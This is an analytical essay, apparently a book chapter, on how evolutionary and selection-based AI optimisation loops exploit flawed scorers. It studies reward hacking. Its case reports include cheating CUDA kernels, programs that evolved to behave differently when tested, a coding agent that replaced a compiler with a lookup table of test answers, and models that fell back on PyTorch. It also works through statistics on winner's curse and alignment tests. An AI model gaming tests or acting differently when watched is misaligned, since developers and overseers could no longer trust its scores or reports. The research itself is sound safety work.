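Seven months later, Sakana's researchers published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They also ran a new version of their system on 200 of the original tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some of the cheating kernels had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times. The evaluation group METR had already flagged about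 40 KernelBench tasks as faulty. Some compared the new kernel with a needlessly slow PyTorch version. Others had outputs so small that rounding errors swamped them, or outputs that hardly changed with the input, so a kernel could ignore the input and still pass.

The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, measures time in more than one way, and includes the backward computations needed for training. The loop achieved speedups of up to 2.5 times on these tasks, so it evidently does find real improvements, though they are much smaller than those first announced. Some kernels had still adapted to the test. The evolved kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage on input sizes that the loop had not used for timing, while those for a more complex operation kept it.

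Sakana trusted its correctness check. The public learned that the check was flawed because the company had released the kernels and someone read them. If Sakana had published only the speedups, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Behaviour that changes under test

A kernel tuned to one input size behaves differently in the test and in use, but anyone can detect this by trying another size. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which evolution produced behavior that hid what a test was supposed to measure. Charles Ofria was working with Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs called digital organisms. Organisms that perform small computing tasks get extra processor time and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, which required preventing any gains in copying speed. Whenever an organism mutated, he paused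 the world, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

Copying speeds levelled off, then began to rise again. Ofria found that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly in the main world.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main world, but speeds still rose. Some organisms performed a speed-boosting task only part of the time. One that performed it half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and some of those that passed sped up afterwards. He finally solved the problem by measuring copying speed in the main world along each lineage and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

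The organisms could not have intended this, because every change came from random mutation and none of them had any representation of being tested. The test deleted mutants that were fast while being tested, so the only fast mutants that survived were those that ran slower during the test. A safety test that decides which candidates survive can exert the same pressure if candidates can respond differently to test inputs and real ones. A language model that recognises a test could deliberately write code to suit it, but test-dependent behaviour can also evolve without intent. Good behaviour on a test is therefore weaker evidence about a candidate if the loop has used the same test for selection.

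### How often loops game their scorers

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a study by Weco AI researchers for the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures how common gaming is, which individual cases cannot show. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprinted it in full in *SpecBench*, a larger study of the same problem. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) each ran three separate 100-step searches on every task. At each step the model proposed changes to the code, and a tree search used a public score to decide which candidates to develop further. The researchers also scored the results with a private evaluation that the models never saw. They counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the public score without improving the private one.

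The KernelBench experiments used 43 tasks. The public score was the speedup of a kernel run on its own, while the private evaluation measured how fast a complete model trained with that kernel. The ALE-Bench experiments used ten problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. The public score covered a few test instances, and the private score covered the full hidden set. By the study's definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs counted as reward hacking.

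On KernelBench, the gap between public and private gains grew with longer search. The share of tasks with a public gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a private gain after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. These figures are differences between two success rates, although the abstract presents them as rates of reward hacking. A task that gains only in private cancels out one that gains only in public, so the actual rate of reward hacking at each point must be at least as high as the difference.

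The study also tested a remedy called retrospection. At certain points the model reviewed the search's code changes and scores so far and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If so, later prompts included a warning, but the scorer stayed the same.

| When the model reviewed the search | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
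| after a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| after a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| after a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| after each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score cut hacking by 19 points on KernelBench but raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. The results of random reviews are even harder to interpret. On KernelBench, reviewing 15% of steps cut hacking by 17 points, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not help, and there is no obvious reason for the difference. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since each KernelBench figure is based on nearly 400 runs. The ALE-Bench figures are based on only ten problems. A developer would need to test this kind of self-critique on the task at hand before relying on it.

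### Cheating or overfitting

The study defines reward hacking broadly. On ALE-Bench it amounts to overfitting, where a program fits the visible test instances so closely that it does no better on others. A scheduling program can overfit without containing anything a reviewer would call a cheat. The definition would also count any programming-contest run in EvoTrace in which the public score rose and the private one did not.

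The KernelBench rate mixes several things. Some kernels disabled the gradients that training needs, handled only a narrow set of input shapes, or changed the numerical precision of the whole program. These are faults, whether or not the model had any reason to know how people would use the kernel. But an honest kernel can also fail the private evaluation. If an operation takes up a fraction f of the total running time and becomes s times faster, then

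```
speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)
```

If an operation takes 2% of a model's running time and becomes 1.5 times faster, the whole model speeds up by 0.7%. Ordinary timing variation could easily hide that gain, and the study would then record a correct, faster kernel as reward hacking. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time could have been misclassified in the same way.

The 73.8% is thus better read as an estimate of how often the public score was misleading than as a rate of cheating. The cause of a misleading score matters mainly for choosing a remedy. More varied tests reduce overfitting, but they do little to stop a candidate that can read the answers or interfere with the scoring code.

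### SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure the problem in larger programs. It has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests, 93 on average, combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may require all three in one query. The measure of gaming is the difference between the two pass rates:

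```
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed
```

The researchers tried the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode with three search strategies. Nearly all combinations passed almost every visible test, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones under all three strategies. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, though never zero. Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. No gap exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, whereas some runs on tasks over 25,000 lines passed every visible test and no hidden one, a gap of 100 points.

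The most blatant exploit occurred in a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the tree search that chose between candidates, selected the table over this working compiler because the table's visible score was higher.

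Such deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical case, a database passed all visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for each feature worked alone but did not share information with the rest. Whether that counts as gaming is debatable. If a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass 95% of the single-feature tests but only about 81% of the tests that combine four features. That is a gap of 14 points even if nobody optimised for the visible tests. SpecBench cannot separate this effect from that of searching against the visible tests, so its gaps are an upper limit on gaming.

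Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without any search against SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function with two parameters. The developers had worked from a large standard test suite that contained only valid programs, so their score never measured whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. Human supervision had not prevented this omission, which is the same kind as in the GenProg case.

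Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has had no incentive to, and to help less when the work is beyond its ability.

### Similar exploits under gradient training

Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin, a kernel-writing model, with policy-gradient reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks. Kevin is the closest available comparison with Sakana's loop. Each kernel scored 0 if its output was wrong, or 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch if its output was correct.

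In early experiments with smaller models, the researchers often saw kernels that called PyTorch. Some copied the PyTorch code, and others inherited it from the reference program. Still others contained a broken CUDA kernel and fell back on PyTorch when it failed. All of these gave the right answer at about PyTorch's speed, so they earned around 1.3 points without a working new kernel. The researchers also tried rewarding code just for compiling, and the model produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

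They explain why weak models were especially prone to this. The training method samples 16 kernels for a task and measures how many standard deviations each score is from the group's average. If 15 honest attempts fail and one copy of PyTorch scores 1.3, the copy is nearly four standard deviations above the average, so training strongly reinforces it. A variation-and-selection loop would do something similar, since the only candidate with a positive score would become the parent of the next round.

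A stronger starting model reduced the problem but did not remove it. On tasks that required merging several operations into one kernel, the model merged the easy ones and left the compute-heavy one to PyTorch. The researchers then scored any kernel 0 if it contained PyTorch's ready-made operations or commands for fallback and inheritance.

No experiment has yet compared how often the two methods exploit the same scorer. Lange and colleagues compared their loop with Kevin on 200 KernelBench tasks, and the loop's speedups were much larger, but most of that advantage came from loopholes in the benchmark. Kevin's developers had already closed some of those loopholes for training, so the difference may reflect the scorers more than the methods.

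Exploits are easier to correct in evolutionary search than in a trained model. Sakana's exploits were in individual kernels, which people could read, test and delete. A model trained with a faulty score may repeat the exploit in every kernel it writes afterwards, and correcting it requires more training. This advantage of evolution is limited, because deleting a kernel does not change the language model that proposed it.

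## How selection amplifies scoring errors

Any random error in a scorer's results can mislead a search loop, even if the scorer has no bugs and leaks no answers. The top-scoring candidate probably had a favourable error, so its score tends to exceed its true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

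### The winner's curse in numbers

Let a candidate's score U be the sum of its true value V and an error X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, V with a standard deviation of 1 and X with a standard deviation of σ. Candidates that score u then have an average true value of

```
average V  =  u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))  =  u / (1 + σ²)
```

With σ = 1, on average half of any high score is error. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6, but its true value is about 2.3. With σ = 2, the best candidate scores about 7.2, but its true value is only about 1.4. A scorer without error would have found a candidate with a true value of about 3.2.

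| Candidates | Best score, σ = 1 | Its true value | Best score, σ = 2 | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The loop with the noisier scorer produces a higher top score but a worse candidate, so anyone who compared the two loops by their top scores would choose the wrong one. Under these assumptions, a larger search still improves the selected candidate in both loops, but the top score exaggerates the improvement.

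Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates scores in loops where small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model sees its current instruction and some of its failures, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a fixed set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used in the search. When the loop selected on 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

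The prompt optimiser GEPA had the same problem. Hu and Tang ran it with 16 validation questions on three tasks: classifying questions by answer type (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on the 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
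| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

These figures apply to the scores GEPA uses to choose between prompts, which are also the scores a user sees during a run. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so the figures do not cast doubt on them.

The model with normal errors understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that the average candidate is neutral. In Hu and Tang's loops, most rewrites after the first did harm, and only 4 to 39% were improvements, depending on the setting. If a change lowers true performance by 5 points and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, a keep-if-better rule will accept the change 16% of the time. When accepted, such a change will appear to be a gain of 2.6 points on average. A loop that keeps proposing such changes and draws fresh test questions each round will get steadily worse, even though its log shows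 every accepted change as an improvement.

Most loops reuse the same questions to score candidates, so an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat it. This may keep out harmful changes, but also some good ones. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this "lock-in" but could not isolate the cause.

They also tried stricter acceptance rules, such as a significance test or a second check on reserved questions, but none beat the simple rule of keeping a new instruction if it scored better over whole runs. Using more selection questions raised the real gains on TREC but not on GSM8K. The reported gain is easier to correct than the selection. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

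Noisy scores can also look like overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary system from Meta that writes machine-learning code for data-science competitions. In experiments with an earlier system, choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The researchers suspected that much of this gap came from unreliable scores. Some programs reported their own scores, bugs inflated other scores, and random splits of the data let weak programs survive by luck. The new system splits the data once, hides the answers, scores every program in a separate container and reserves a tenth of the labelled data for choosing the final program. With these changes, results kept improving between 24 and 72 hours of search, and the researchers concluded that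 noise, rather than memorised data, had caused the earlier declines in results.

A second, independent measurement exposes random scoring errors because they vary from one measurement to the next, but it won't expose a fault in the scorer that gives the same candidate the same wrong score every time.

### Rare but very large errors

The damage from scoring errors depends on how large the errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed quantity. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

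Kwa and colleagues ask what happens to the true value V of candidates whose score U passes a threshold t, as the threshold rises:

```
light-tailed error:   average V, given U ≥ t   →   infinity
heavy-tailed error:   average V, given U ≥ t   →   average V of all candidates
```

Both results require the error to be independent of the true value. The first also requires that the true value have no upper limit and that the error's tail fall faster than any exponential. The second requires the true value to have a much lighter tail than the error. A very high score most likely comes from a good candidate with a favourable error when the error is light-tailed, but from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error when it is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, even the strongest selection therefore does no better than picking at random.

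A bug in scoring code can have a similar effect. Suppose the true values again follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug and gets a score of 100, whatever its true value.

| Candidates drawn | Chance that the winner triggered the bug | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
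| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.0 |

With up to about 100 candidates, the search works almost as well as it would with a perfect scorer. An engineer who tested the loop at that scale would probably find nothing wrong, and then lose all of the benefit by running it with a hundred times as many candidates.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer, were mostly consistent with light tails. That is reassuring for reward models, but evolutionary loops often score candidates with programs that measure something like speed. The enormous apparent speedups of Sakana's cheating kernels are what one would expect from a scorer whose errors have no natural limit.

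Capping the score does less for a loop that keeps the highest scorer than for reinforcement learning, where Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Such a loop uses only the order of the scores, so lowering the buggy score from 100 to 10 still leaves it the highest if honest candidates all score below 10. A cap helps only if honest candidates can reach it too, because they then tie with the exploit and the loop can choose among them at random.

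Even when errors are light-tailed, strong selection can fail to find the best candidates if the size of the error depends on the true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the scorer is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation above or below the average, and very noisy for those in between. Nearly all extreme scores then come from the noisy middle, so however hard the loop selects, it ends up with a candidate no more than one standard deviation above average. The same could happen with a judge that scores excellent and terrible work accurately but mediocre work erratically.

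### How far best-of-n can go

Researchers often measure the strength of optimisation by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the outputs that a method returns with those that the model produced to begin with. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for best-of-n

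```
KL  ≤  log n − (n − 1)/n
```

At n = 1,000 the limit is 5.9, using natural logarithms. The formula comes from ranking all possible outputs by score, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Many earlier papers treated the formula as exact. It is nearly exact when each output is very unlikely, but it can be far too high otherwise. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, even with a million draws.

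Best-of-n sampling can make any particular output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, which limits how often selection can return a rare exploit. If a model writes a certain exploit once in a million samples, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in 1,000 runs, however high it scores.

### Reward that rises and then falls

The experiment behind most later work on this subject is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so the researchers at OpenAI used a large reward model in their place and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones, either with best-of-n or with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed two different curves:

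```
best-of-n:                R = d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning:   R = d (α − β log d)
```

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further, measured by KL divergence, before true reward peaked. This larger distance does not show that reinforcement learning is safer or more dangerous, because a model can change in many ways unrelated to the score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted true reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

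Independent normal errors cannot produce the fall, because under that assumption true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Later studies have extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the rise and fall mathematically for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs, and proposes selecting less aggressively when scores are high but unreliable. An imperfect scorer does not always produce this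 shape. Wahi points out that a scorer that adds the same constant to every true value scores every candidate wrongly but still ranks them all correctly.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the peak to the amount of data behind the scorer. If a reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

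```
√ min(log M, K)
```

The paper models the problem as choosing the best of many normally distributed values using only a set of comparisons. The comparisons can identify a good answer only among those they cover, so once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no reliable information to guide it. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted both best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Collecting more data is an inefficient remedy on its own, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

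### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares three ways of changing what a model produces: updating its weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. The comparison uses a made-up task with only five possible outputs, so everything can be calculated exactly.

| Output | Original probability | True value | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
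| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Scorer B slightly underrates c and inaccurately scores a, which is worthless and makes up half of the model's outputs. It scores the other outputs accurately. Before any optimisation, the average true value of the model's outputs is 0.31.

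With scorer A, best-of-n at first raises the average true value, which reaches 0.68 at n = 8 because selection mostly returns c. The true value then falls to 0.29 at n = 100, slightly below the starting point, and to 0.10 at n = 1,000, where nearly every winner is e. The average score rises throughout, from 0.30 to almost 1. With scorer B, selection never improves the average true value, and even best-of-2 lowers it to 0.18.

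Wahi models weight training with a formula that can shift probability freely between all five outputs, as an idealised reinforcement learner would. Prompting can shift probability only along one fixed direction and up to a limit.

| Method, at the end of its budget | True value with scorer A | True value with scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weight training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
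| Prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Prompting is protected from scorer A's error because it can't move the model all the way to e. This limit helps little against scorer B, whose error lies where the model already is. The ranking of the methods also depends on their budgets. At n = 8, best-of-n would have had the best result with scorer A. The example contains no real prompts or training runs, so it can't show which method exploits scorer errors more in practice, only that the answer depends on where those errors are.

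One method can move a model further from its starting point than another and still be less exposed to scoring errors. In Wahi's counterexample, a model has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the scorer wrongly gives the second one a score of 1. One method can change the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and another can change them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first moves the model much further, with a KL divergence of 0.280 against 0.013, but it makes the overrated output less likely. The largest error it can reach is therefore the one it started with, an average score of 0.33 for worthless work. The second method can raise that average to 0.40.

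Wahi does prove two more limited results. If one method can produce every distribution that another can, its worst possible error is at least as large, although a real search may never find it. And if the scorer's errors all lie within an interval of width M, moving a KL divergence of d away from the start can change the average error by at most

```
M √(d/2)
```

This guarantee is useful only for small n. The change can never exceed M, so the formula is informative only while d is below 2, and the best-of-n limit on d passes 2 at n = 20. A loop that scores thousands of candidates gets no useful protection from it.

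### What inheritance adds

Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each of which the proposer makes with a probability of 1/1,000. An independent draw contains both with a probability of one in a million, so best-of-n needs about a million candidates to find the exploit. If an evolutionary loop keeps the first change when it turns up, it needs about 1,000 candidates to find that change and another 1,000 to find the second. In general, for k changes that each have probability p:

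```
independent draws:   about 1/pᵏ candidates
with inheritance:    about k/p candidates
```

For three changes, the figures are a billion and 3,000. A limit on the number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to which exploits a loop can reach.

The calculation assumes that the first change survives on its own. It will if it raises the score, and it may if it leaves the score unchanged and the loop doesn't discard ties. If it lowers the score, the loop normally drops it, and inheritance gives no advantage unless the archive keeps the half-finished exploit. Scorers that give partial credit are more likely to reward the intermediate steps towards an exploit, but also those towards an honest improvement. In the sorting example, the loop reached ABA through a program only one instruction shorter than the seed. Inheritance makes the search more powerful without favouring exploits as such, and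 the outcome depends on whether the honest or the dishonest route has a score that rises at every step.

The contrast is weaker when a language model proposes the changes, because it may make both in a single edit, in which case their probabilities are no longer independent.

The limit on KL divergence doesn't carry over to loops either. Wahi notes that when a search changes a prompt and then selects among outputs, the best-of-n limit applies relative to the changed prompt, and no general rule exists for adding up the divergence from successive steps. The same problem arises in every round of an evolutionary loop.

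The two kinds of error also differ in whether they are inherited. If a parent won because its test questions happened to suit it, its children lose that advantage when they face new questions, but if it won through an exploit in its code, they inherit the exploit. Over many rounds with fresh questions, exploits can therefore accumulate while luck averages out, which makes luck the less dangerous error for a developer. Animal breeders use a formula of the same form as the one for the winner's curse to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will keep.

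### Filtering, training and evolution

The score discussed so far measures performance. A developer might also want to test alignment, meaning whether a model has the goals its developers intended. Some alignment researchers argue that how a developer uses such a test matters as much as its accuracy.

In one example, 10% of the training methods on a list produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. If a developer trains 100 models and discards those that fail, 9 of the 10 aligned models remain, along with 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

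Now suppose the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, and that a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass without making it aligned. Training will make that change. All 100 models will then pass but only 10 will be aligned, so a pass will give no evidence that a model is aligned.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but only under fairly strong assumptions. The models have to be independent samples, and the developer has to accept any model that passes, because choosing the highest scorer would bring back the winner's curse. The result also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, filtering raises the share of aligned models to only about 2%. The researchers who make the argument also acknowledge that developers don't sample methods at random, since they use earlier results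 to decide what to try next.

The 10% is less certain than the 50%. Critics reply that training against a test can change how many models are aligned in the first place. In terms of odds,

```
odds of alignment after passing  =  odds before the test  ×  P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)
```

Training on the test may be worthwhile even if it pushes the last ratio down to 1, provided it raises the odds before the test by a larger factor. In the example, it would have to increase the share of aligned models from 10% to over 50%. The critics think this is most plausible early in training, when a model's values are still forming and it can't yet fake the test. They also doubt that the samples are independent. Methods devised by the same people are likely to share the same flaws, so a run of failures should lower confidence in the model that finally passes. Cost is another objection. Only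 18% of models pass, so a developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

The objection about cost is weak for an evolutionary loop, which can discard thousands of cheap candidates. But the loop also breeds new candidates from existing ones, and we can extend the example to show the effect. Suppose each model that fails gets one mutated child. The child has its parent's alignment and passes with probability 0.5 regardless of alignment.

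| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the start | 10 | 90 |
| Pass at once | 9 | 9 |
| Fail, but have a child that passes | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Total that pass | 9.5 | 49.5 |

Of the 59 models that pass, 9.5 (about 16%) are aligned. If the children that fail get a mutated child of their own, the aligned share falls to 12%, and one more round lowers it to 11%. The loop approaches the result of training against the test, and most of the drop in the aligned share happens in the first round.

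The size of the mutations also matters. If a mutation changed so much that the child was in effect a new sample, with its own 10% chance of being aligned, the figure would stay at 50%. Small mutations cause the problem because they can change a test result without changing anything else. Much the same process occurred in Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to stop copying themselves during tests.

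Evolution therefore lies between filtering and training, depending on how the developer uses the test. A test works as a filter when the developer applies it once, to finished candidates from a search that never used it, but acts more like a training signal when the developer uses it to choose which candidates reproduce.

### What is specific to selection

Many of these effects occur in any method that optimises a score. Reinforcement learning also makes overrated outputs more common, and the true reward can rise and then fall. It can also build an exploit in stages, because reinforcing the first change makes the second more likely to appear alongside it. In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to an evolutionary loop than best-of-n is.

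Policy-gradient training, like evolution, can find exploits that go through files, clocks or memory. It never differentiates the score, so it doesn't need a gradient through an answer file on disk, which no one could calculate. If the model happens to open the file and scores well, the update makes opening the file more likely, just as selection would keep a program that did so. Early versions of Kevin, a kernel-writing model, learned through such updates to call PyTorch.

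Selection differs most clearly from policy-gradient training in how much can depend on a single measurement. A loop that keeps only the top scorer will adopt a candidate because of one lucky run or one very large scoring error. Policy-gradient training averages over many outputs, so a lucky score is only one of many influences on the weights, and an exploit usually has to recur before it dominates. This is a difference of degree, because an extreme reward can also distort a gradient update, and evolution strategies average over many noisy copies of a model instead of keeping one winner.

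Selection can also change ordinary code and tools, so an exploit may end up in a part of the system that no one thinks of as trained. Developers often use selection without calling it evolutionary search. For example, a developer who trains twenty models by gradient descent and releases the one with the best test results has run best-of-20 selection, and should expect the published results to somewhat overstate the model's performance.

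## Selection applied to model weights

Evolved weights are billions of numbers, which a developer can't read the way they can read an evolved program. Two methods apply selection to weights. Population-based training adds selection between models to gradient training, while evolution strategies use selection without the gradient. Researchers can start evolution strategies and gradient training from the same model and give them the same reward, so comparing them is the best available test of whether selection is safer or riskier than gradient training.

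### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method at DeepMind. Each model trains by ordinary gradient steps with its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. At intervals, the system compares the models' scores. In one version, a model in the bottom fifth discards its weights and settings, copies both from a random model in the top fifth, and multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2. Training then continues. In an invented round with five models, each fifth is a single model:

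| Model | Learning rate | Validation score | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 71 | keeps training |
| B | 0.0030 | 68 | keeps training |
| C | 0.0003 | 64 | keeps training |
| D | 0.0001 | 59 | keeps training |
| E | 0.0100 | 41 | copies A's weights and continues at 0.0008 or 0.0012 |

Two of the five models now have A's weights. If the new learning rate works better, the copy will overtake A and other models will copy it. Over a whole run, this process produces a schedule of settings that no engineer wrote. On tasks in 3D environments, 40 models trained with this method averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 models trained with random settings. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) used the method to train WaveNet, a speech synthesis model.

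The score in the table comes from validation data, but it determines which weights are kept, so it acts as a training signal. In a translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues selected on validation quality, which rose by 0.52 points. Quality on a separate test set rose by 0.35 points, so about a third of the apparent improvement did not carry over.

Selection also favours quick gains. Good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training. Lowering it tends to raise the score at once, so population-based training can lower it too early and end up with a worse model. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) aims to fix this weakness. The same pressure acts against any setting that lowers the score now but raises it later, or that improves something the score doesn't measure. For example, many developers add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning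 to keep the model's outputs close to those of the original model. If the loop can mutate the penalty's strength, it will select weaker penalties whenever they raise the score.

Copying carries over everything in the weights, including traits that no one scored. In each of the two family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues plotted, all the final models descended from one initial model. Suppose 2 of 40 initial models have a quirk that does not affect the score. The common ancestor then has a 1 in 20 chance of being one of those two. If it is, all 40 final models will probably have the quirk, and otherwise probably none will. Comparing the final models with each other would not expose a quirk they all share. A developer who wants independent models to check one another should train them in separate populations.

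Population-based training can also evolve the reward. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, described in *Science* in 2019, each learned by gradient training from their own reward, a weighted sum of game events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Population-based training mutated those weights and selected agents that won matches. People can read the evolved reward weights, unlike the network's weights. But an agent that learned to value tagging because it usually helped to win might keep tagging opponents when it no longer helps.

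Recent relatives of the method use language models to adjust training. *LLMZero* (2026) lets an AI agent change the settings of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. These settings include the KL penalty, which the agent mostly raised and lowered as conditions changed. It did not simply remove the penalty, which had been a concern about this kind of search. However, this agent diagnoses problems in the training run rather than just copying the top scorer.

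*EvoTrainer* (2026) evolves the training set-up alongside the model. It documents two software-engineering runs that collapsed when the reward included a factor for efficiency. In one, the agent went from 37 turns per task to a single turn within 150 steps, too few turns to read code, edit it and test the result. Gradient training produced this exploit. An outer loop that compares whole runs can discard such a run, provided its own score doesn't also reward brevity.

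There is little direct evidence about the safety of population-based training. Papers on the method mainly report performance, stability and cost. The concerns about hidden traits and evolved rewards are inferred from how the method works rather than from measured failures.

### The evolution-strategies update

In each round, an evolution strategy scores N noisy copies of a model with weights θ and then moves the original model:

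```
copy n:   θ + σ εₙ,  with score Rₙ
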